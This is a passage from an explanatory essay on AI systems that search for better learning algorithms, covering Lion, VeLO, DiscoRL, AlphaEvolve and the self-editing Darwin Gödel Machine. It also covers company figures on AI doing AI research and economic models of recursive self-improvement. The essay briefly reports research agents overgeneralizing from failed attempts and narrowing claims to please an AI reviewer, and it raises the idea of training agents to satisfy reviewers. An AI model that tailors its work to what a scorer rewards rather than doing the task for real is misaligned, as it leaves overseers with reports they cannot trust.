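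The best program also beat simple hand-designed networks on other collections of pictures, so its advantage wasn't limited to its training tasks. But those networks were far behind the best of the time. In 2020 the search rediscovered what people had known for decades, which is impressive for a blind search but didn't produce a better learning algorithm.

A later search at Google gave up the empty start and got something useful. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a better *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. They started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, and let an evolutionary search rewrite it. The search scored the variants on small training jobs, and the researchers checked promising ones on larger jobs, because many rules that work on small networks fail on big ones. They then simplified the winner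 by hand and named it Lion. At each step, Lion computes

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

where g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients, and then changes each weight w to

w − η(sign(c) + λw)

Here β₁, η and λ are settings that people choose. Unusually, the sign function keeps only whether c is positive or negative, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the small λ term. Lion also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

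Chen and colleagues found that Lion improved the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and trained language models about as well as the standard methods or somewhat better. Its benefits thus carried over to language models and large image models well outside the small tasks used in the search. The gains varied a lot and shrank when each training step used only a few examples. Lion is probably the clearest early case of a search producing a new part for learning algorithms in general, although people contributed much to both its starting point and its final form.

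### Learning rules inside a network

A learning rule can be a neural network instead of a formula. In *VeLO* (2022), by Metz and colleagues at Google, the whole optimiser is a neural network that takes in information about the training run and outputs the change to each weight. The researchers improved this network by trying it on a huge variety of small training jobs and scoring it on how well the trained networks did at the end of each job. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or over 300 years on a single TPU, Google's own AI chip.

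The search that produced VeLO covered an enormous variety of jobs, and VeLO was supposed to work without the usual tuning of settings for each one. It generally beat standard optimisers on a collection of 83 test jobs, even when those optimisers had been tuned. But Metz and colleagues also reported that it did poorly on much larger models and much longer training runs than the search had included. Rezk and colleagues tested it on an independent benchmark in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) and found that it had a setting that needed tuning after all, was no faster than its competitors and didn't reliably find better solutions.

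A more successful attempt concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. In the usual algorithms, people choose which quantities the agent learns to predict, such as the total reward it can expect from each action. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 forerunner of this work, called it an open question whether a program could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

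In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave their agents extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. It starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. Hundreds of agents play in parallel, each in its own environment. The researchers calculate how a small adjustment to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, then make the adjustment and repeat. Because the search calculates which way to adjust the rule, rather than relying on the trial and error of the basic loop, it can handle a rule as complicated as a neural network.

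The search produced the first version of the rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then used the rule, unchanged, to train new agents on two collections that the search had not used, ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, whose tasks take place in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. Next, they added these collections to the search, which produced Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the search included more environments and a wider variety of them.

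Some of the extra predictions turned out to be of upcoming large rewards or of how varied the agent's future choices would be, though nobody had told the agents to predict either.

This is good evidence for the self-application idea, because the meta-network has only one job and the rule it contains helps agents learn tasks that the search never used. But all the tasks are games or simulations that provide a score, and the agents can play them as often as needed. That is very different from chemistry or running a company, where a single attempt may take months. The researchers also still designed the agents' networks, the environments and the method for improving the meta-network.

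### The dispute over AlphaChip

Searches can also improve the hardware that learning algorithms run on. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, describes AlphaChip, an agent that decides where to put a chip's large components. It places them one at a time, then gets a reward based on estimates of total wire length and wiring congestion. It practises on earlier chip designs before it starts on a new one. The paper reports that in less than six hours, AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used it for several generations of its TPUs.

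Other specialists disputed this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as well as they could and compared it with commercial software and with *simulated annealing*. Simulated annealing is an old technique that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for accepting them. The older methods usually did better. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, added a note that it was looking into the criticisms, and removed the note in 2024.

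Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), objected that the critics hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. The first objection is strong because AlphaChip was supposed to learn from one chip how to lay out another, and an agent that starts from nothing on each chip can't show whether that works. But Google's best evidence comes from its own chips, which outsiders can't use for a comparison, so the critics couldn't easily have run the experiment Google wanted. AlphaChip seems to have produced layouts good enough for Google to manufacture, but it is much less certain that it beats the best conventional methods on chips in general. Because it searches for layouts, its contribution to learning algorithms is indirect.

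### AlphaEvolve

Most of these searches could choose only from options their designers had provided, such as a list of layer types. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch instead used a language model to rewrite programs. It found new results on the cap set problem, a question about how many points fit in a grid with no three on a line. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs found the reported result, which suggests that the method worked, but unreliably.

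*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from the language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs thousands of suggestions.

AlphaEvolve starts with a working program from a user, who marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. It picks an earlier program from its database, shows it to a language model along with a few other good ones and their scores, and asks for an improvement. It runs the new version on easy tests first and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising. Then it stores the program and its scores in the database. Scoring one candidate can take as much as 100 hours of computing, spread across many machines. AlphaEvolve used two versions of Gemini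 2.0, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally suggest better ones.

The best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, or matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to do it with 48, if the entries may be complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found improvements for 14 matrix sizes in all. These methods are exact for every pair of matrices of the right size, so unlike a trained network, they can't fail on unfamiliar inputs. However, they are only useful for multiplying matrices.

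Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to fit 593 spheres around a central one, where the previous record was 592. For many of these problems, one program made quick progress from a poor starting point and a different one then refined the answer. AlphaEvolve is quite general because the same loop works in geometry and number theory, but the programs it produces are often specialised even within a single problem.

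Google has used several of the programs AlphaEvolve found. One assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres, and recovers on average 0.7% of their total computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Novikov and colleagues tested it before the rollout on recent workloads that weren't part of the search, and measurements afterwards confirmed the result. This is strong evidence that the program works on new examples of the same task, though it is fitted to Google's particular mix of jobs. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future TPU by removing unnecessary bits, but Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

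The results don't seem to depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that the system is regularly used in TPU design, and that it took two days to find a better rule for managing a computer's short-term storage, which had previously taken people months. It also says that a network for planning electricity grids went from finding a workable solution 14% of the time to over 88%, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the company's own claims, and it gives few details about how the results were measured.

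One project is closer to the search for learning algorithms. According to a summary on DAIR.AI's site, *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find new rules for learning to play games with hidden information, such as poker, and one of them, VAD-CFR, outperformed the best existing rules.

### How much does a faster kernel save?

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve uses. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices. These are too big for a chip's fast memory, so a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, has to divide them into tiles. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size and scored each rule by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The researchers kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search and tested the final rule on that half.

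Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. To see how the two numbers fit together, suppose that a part of a job takes a share f of the total time. If that part becomes s times as fast, it takes f/s instead of f, so the saving is

f − f/s = f(1 − 1/s)

A 23% increase in speed means s = 1.23, so the kernel takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its old time and saves 18.7% of it. If this makes up 1% of the total, then

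f = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

But "23% faster" can also mean that something takes 23% less time. In that case f = 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Neither the announcement nor the white paper says which meaning is intended, though "speedup" more often refers to speed. The 1% is also rounded. If the true saving was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, and 23% refers to speed, the kernel's share of training was between about 2.7% and 8%. The share was therefore probably around 5%, but the numbers are too rough for a more precise estimate.

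Because this kernel takes up 5.3% of training time, AlphaEvolve's improvements to it could shorten training by at most 5.3%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, each in a part that still had room for improvement.

The saving in people's time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write that engineers used to spend several months tuning such a kernel, which now takes days of automated experiments. In the announcement the earlier figure is weeks, so the size of this saving isn't clear either.

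A faster kernel makes Gemini's learning algorithm cheaper to run but doesn't change what Gemini learns from its data. It helps general AI only in the way that a cheaper chip does.

### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that improves at least part of itself. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but Zhang and colleagues replaced its proofs, which they consider impossible in practice, with tests. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, had proposed AI-generating algorithms six years earlier.

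The system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent looks at its own failures on a benchmark, suggests a new feature for itself and writes it. If the changed agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. In each round the system picks an agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It can pick any agent, even a poor one, in case its descendants do better. The best agent did descend from two that scored worse than their own parents.

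Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several languages). To save money, they tested every agent on a few tasks first and gave more tasks only to the promising agents. One run on SWE-bench still took about two weeks. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of files, and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best one.

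The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent from the search. It includes tests with other language models and on the benchmark the search hadn't used.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Same agent, with the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Same agent, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
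| Same agent, on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Same agent, on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The improvements clearly carry over between benchmarks to some extent, but more from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which gained only 4.5 of the 30 points available on SWE-bench. Both benchmarks also test programming, so this is transfer within a single field.

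The Polyglot run shows why the scores from a search need checking, too. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark, which includes those 50. The starting agent solved about 14% of both, so the gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark.

To test whether self-improvement helped, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. This version improved at first, then levelled off well below the full system. That supports their assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving agents, at least over 80 rounds. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent also did worse than the full system.

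However, the language model itself never changed. Zhang and colleagues say the system could in principle rewrite the code that trains the model, but they left this out because of the cost. So the system found better ways to use a fixed model but didn't produce a better learning algorithm. They acknowledge that the model's abilities limit how much the system can improve. The rules for choosing agents from the archive were also fixed.

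Later systems remove some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by evaluating whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit its own procedure for making changes, and credits it with gains in more than one field. It is the closest of these successors to Schmidhuber's original idea, and gains outside programming would be an advance on the Darwin Gödel Machine. However, someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

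### Who proposes the changes?

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each do a narrow job, but both rely on a general language model to propose changes, which weakens them as evidence that narrow tools are enough to design better algorithms. Lenat found that small changes to Eurisko's rules usually produced nonsense. A language model's suggestions are much more likely to make sense because it was trained on an enormous amount of code and machine learning research. When AlphaEvolve worked on matrix multiplication, its changes included replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW and adding random noise to help the search explore, both ideas published years before. Novikov and colleagues say that the model's knowledge of the world replaces the handwritten rules that older evolutionary searches used to change programs.

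Experiments with AlphaEvolve also show that both the quality of the language model and the loop contribute to its results. On the matrix problem, it did clearly worse when it used only a single small language model, and also when it couldn't build on its earlier programs.

The older systems are better evidence for narrow tools. Zoph and Le's controller had no information except which networks had scored well, AutoML-Zero changed programs at random, and DiscoRL's meta-network learned its rule from games alone. All three found something that worked, and DiscoRL's rule was competitive with the best that people had designed. But Zoph and Le's controller depended on a search space full of human ideas, and AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered old ones. DiscoRL searches only for one kind of rule, so it can't propose a different sort of memory for the agent, whereas a language model can.

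A narrower proposer might still be enough. FunSearch's language models were small and trained only on code. The weaker model in the AlphaEvolve experiment was smaller but no less broad, so that comparison is weak evidence about whether a proposer needs to know anything besides programming and mathematics. A better test would compare two equally strong programming models in AlphaEvolve, one trained only on those two subjects and the other also trained on history, medicine and other subjects.

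## Are general models now improving learning algorithms?

In AlphaEvolve, a language model suggests changes inside a loop that people set up for each problem. AI companies now also give language models much of the everyday work of AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and working out why some fail. It is harder to tell how much this improves learning algorithms, because most published figures measure things that are easier to count, such as lines of code or hours of agent time.

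### The companies' own figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model the same test. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

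The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Comparing models is more informative, since they all do the same task. But faster code, like AlphaEvolve's kernel, doesn't improve how well a learning algorithm learns.

Another Anthropic experiment dealt more directly with how models learn. Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.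 The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Google's researchers had the same problem in the search that produced the Lion optimiser.

Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of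 its size and wording, and because people are bad at estimating such gains.

A model's judgement about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than researchers.

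In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none was at AL5.

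This is a large change in six months, but the index measures who does the work rather than how fast the field advances. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and still make discoveries at the old rate if the other three quarters limited its speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

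In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend a day on work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

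The agents also still need help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), working outside the companies, tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. In their method, called a *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of a good research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's attempt as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

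They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table have changed in character from the tables a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented GPUs and full internet access.

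The engineering went better than most of the team predicted. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' first ideas resembled those the researchers had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too early. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called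 this generalization from a few failed attempts a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent the whole budget in just over two days, but it didn't make a novel contribution either.

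Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the grades were low enough that a moderate bias wouldn't change the verdict. How long the verdict will hold is more uncertain, because companies have since released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited the abilities of a related model, Fable 5, in frontier AI research.

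Anthropic's agents did so well on weak supervision, and these agents so badly, at least partly because Anthropic's agents could measure their progress with a score. There is no similar score for judging whether a dataset is convincing or an idea is worth another week of work.

How much this matters depends on how much AI research is of the second kind. Anthropic argues that big new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, research could speed up a lot even if Claude never learned to pick good problems, because each person could direct far more work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones frontier development depends on.

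### When would the loop feed itself?

Good's intelligence explosion would not happen if later improvements were much harder to find than earlier ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask when AI systems could keep accelerating their own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers.

A simplified version of their model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles when the total amount of research to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. So each doubling takes

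2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. For r = 2 that is about 0.71, and for r = 1/2 it is 2. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| **All four** | **31** | **48** | **180** |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. In the right-hand column, AI does all the research and software keeps improving, but the fourth doubling takes eight years. In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, so one of the assumptions would have to fail before then.

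### Chips, experiments and waiting

The assumption most likely to fail is that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They also need chips to run their experiments. Suppose a project takes 10 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of computation. If agents cut the first part to one day, the project takes 21 days instead of 30. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

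Experiments use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of its models and the rest went to experiments. There is also some evidence that researchers have more experiments waiting than they can run. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, computing on Astra fell sharply, and within a week researchers had increased their computing on other models by about 85% of the drop.

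Extra researchers might get round a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra people and others extra computing, though this would be expensive.

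Some kinds of improvement are also limited. A kernel that runs at half of its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, so rapid progress on kernels must eventually end. Other improvements may work only in larger training runs, so they would be of little use until somebody built more data centres. The people still involved can also slow progress. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it.

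### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To estimate the strength of the real loop, Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research. The loop then sustains itself if

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third term at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To reach the threshold, the middle term must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold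 if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

No study measures this directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, each point has added about 9% to their output. For each point to have added 15%, they would have to get roughly ten times as much done.

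They consider even the fourfold gain an overestimate, and it concerns people's output, which is only one part of research. But the average could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. (The comparison is also slightly mismatched, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.)

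The result is at least as sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows the threshold under each estimate if research effort triples every year and everything else stays the same.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
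| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. But that estimate is from 2026, and research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

So the calculation points slightly against a self-sustaining loop at the moment. In METR (2026), a note about the paper, two of the researchers behind it call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

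Forecasts differ just as widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't strictly conflict, because an AI could build its successor even if r is 1/2.

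### Neither a narrow tool nor generality first

The argument for self-application was about a narrow system that only designs learning algorithms. The systems that now do parts of this job are broadly trained language models with a lot of further training on code. A model that speeds up a training program can also summarise a contract, so it isn't narrow in the way Zoph and Le's controller was.

But the general models that companies have set to work on algorithms are not equally good at everything. They are far better at the parts of research that a computer can check than at choosing a question or recognising a weak dataset. As Drexler expected, AI seems to be taking over AI research one task at a time, roughly in order of how easy the tasks are to score, but the same few general models, not narrow systems, are taking on all of these tasks.

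This unevenness could grow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. Models could therefore keep getting better at making training efficient while their other abilities improved much more slowly, perhaps because nobody had the right data for them. Self-application would then be very successful without producing general AI. But it could also lead to general AI, if a system optimizing only its benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples.

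There is still little direct evidence that general models have improved learning algorithms themselves, rather than the work around them. The weak-supervision project is a real but small-scale example. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card.

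Their experiment also gives a hint about whether the missing judgement requires something new. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later complained about, such as the hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor ones. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could train agents to score well with them, much as they already train agents to write code that passes tests. Nobody can tell yet whether this would work. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

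## Does training on a narrow task improve general ability?

Michael Nielsen's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, published on Cognitive Medium, imagines a machine that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Nielsen grants for the sake of argument that the machine would understand mathematics deeply. But he argues that it might still be unable to answer a question about a theorem, prove a new one or suggest a useful definition, because it has only learned to use its understanding for translating.

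Nielsen makes the same point about pictures. A program that perfectly names what a picture shows may not be able to outline the objects in it, and one that outlines objects in still pictures may lose track of them between video frames. He therefore doubts that any narrow problem is *AI-complete*, meaning that solving it would produce general AI as a by-product. Further training might make the machine's hidden understanding usable, but he thinks someone would have to show this separately for each new use.

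Researchers have now run many such tests. They usually train otherwise similar models on different data and compare them on tasks the training didn't cover. Factor analysis of benchmark scores can't replace these experiments, because it doesn't show whether training on one subject improved performance on another.

### How one task helps or harms another

A network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on one task changes its behaviour on others. This helps if both tasks need the same internal representation. For example, tracking a reviewer's mood helps a network predict the next word of a review and judge whether the review is favourable. A network that has learned to track mood for the first task has already learned much of what it needs for the second.

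Let L_A and L_B be the network's errors on tasks A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B. One training step on A changes the weights from w to w − ηg_A, where η is a small number. The effect on task B is approximately

change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Suppose a model has only two weights, with η = 0.01 and g_A = (2, 1). If g_B = (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so the error on B falls by 0.03, which is positive transfer. If g_B = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, so the error rises by 0.01, which is negative transfer. The gradients keep changing during training, so this formula, which describes a single step, can't be used to predict the result of a million steps.

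Negative transfer can also occur when a model learns a "default strategy" that works in its training tasks but is wrong in new ones. This caused the worst losses in the *Gym-V* (2026) experiments, which trained models on one family of visual tasks and tested them on others. Training on cognition tasks produced gains totaling 33.1 points across all the families, while training on geometry produced only 17.1 and made the model worse at some other tasks. Games that take many turns showed even less transfer.

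### What a model of Amazon reviews learned

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI for a month to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then left the network unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its 4,096 internal values, using sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative.

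The classifier was right on 91.8% of a standard set of sentences from film reviews, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier result. One of the 4,096 values tracked sentiment. The researchers classified 92.3% of longer film reviews correctly using just that value and a threshold, compared with 92.9% using all the values. When they fixed the value at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

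In this case, Nielsen's missing interface was a threshold on one number. But the network's knowledge was less useful on text that was less like product reviews. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, where location and hospitality matter, it did slightly worse than a method that counts short phrases (95.2% against 95.6%), and labelled examples beyond the first ten or so barely helped. On sentences that described pictures, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", it was clearly worse than older methods at judging how closely related two sentences were. OpenAI's later GPT models learned from much broader collections of text.

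### Gato and four unfamiliar tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, stacking blocks with a robot arm and writing captions for pictures. They turned words, pictures, button presses and joint movements into a single kind of sequence, and Gato learned to predict the next word or action. Most of the recordings it learned from came from specialised programs that were already good at one task. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random play to the expert's score.

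To measure transfer, the researchers left out all the data for four tasks. They then *fine-tuned* several versions of a smaller Gato, training them a little more on a few demonstrations of each task. One version had previously trained on all the other data, one only on tasks from the same family, one only on text and pictures, and one had no previous training.

The version trained on everything did best at swinging up a pole on a cart and at a simulated assembly task. Training on text and pictures alone made no difference to the pole task and made the assembly task harder to learn. Training on similar mazes was nearly enough for a perfect score at collecting apples in a three-dimensional maze, and text and pictures helped too, perhaps because the mazes look fairly realistic. The untrained network did best at Atari boxing, and Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game looked too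 different from everything else.

Transfer was much stronger when the new task was close to an old one. Gato had only ever seen the robot arm put red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network that trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. (Gato's fine-tuning apparently included some simulated demonstrations as well, so the comparison isn't exact.)

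Training on many kinds of task also made Gato worse at Atari games. A network of the same size that trained only on those games beat the average person at 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. Reed and colleagues thought that a larger Gato might do better, but had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. *REGENT* (2024) reports that Gato struggled with an unfamiliar Atari game whatever data it had trained on. It also presents a smaller agent that looks up relevant demonstrations while it acts. This agent did significantly better than an open copy of Gato, though it trained on only about a tenth as much data.

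### Code as training data

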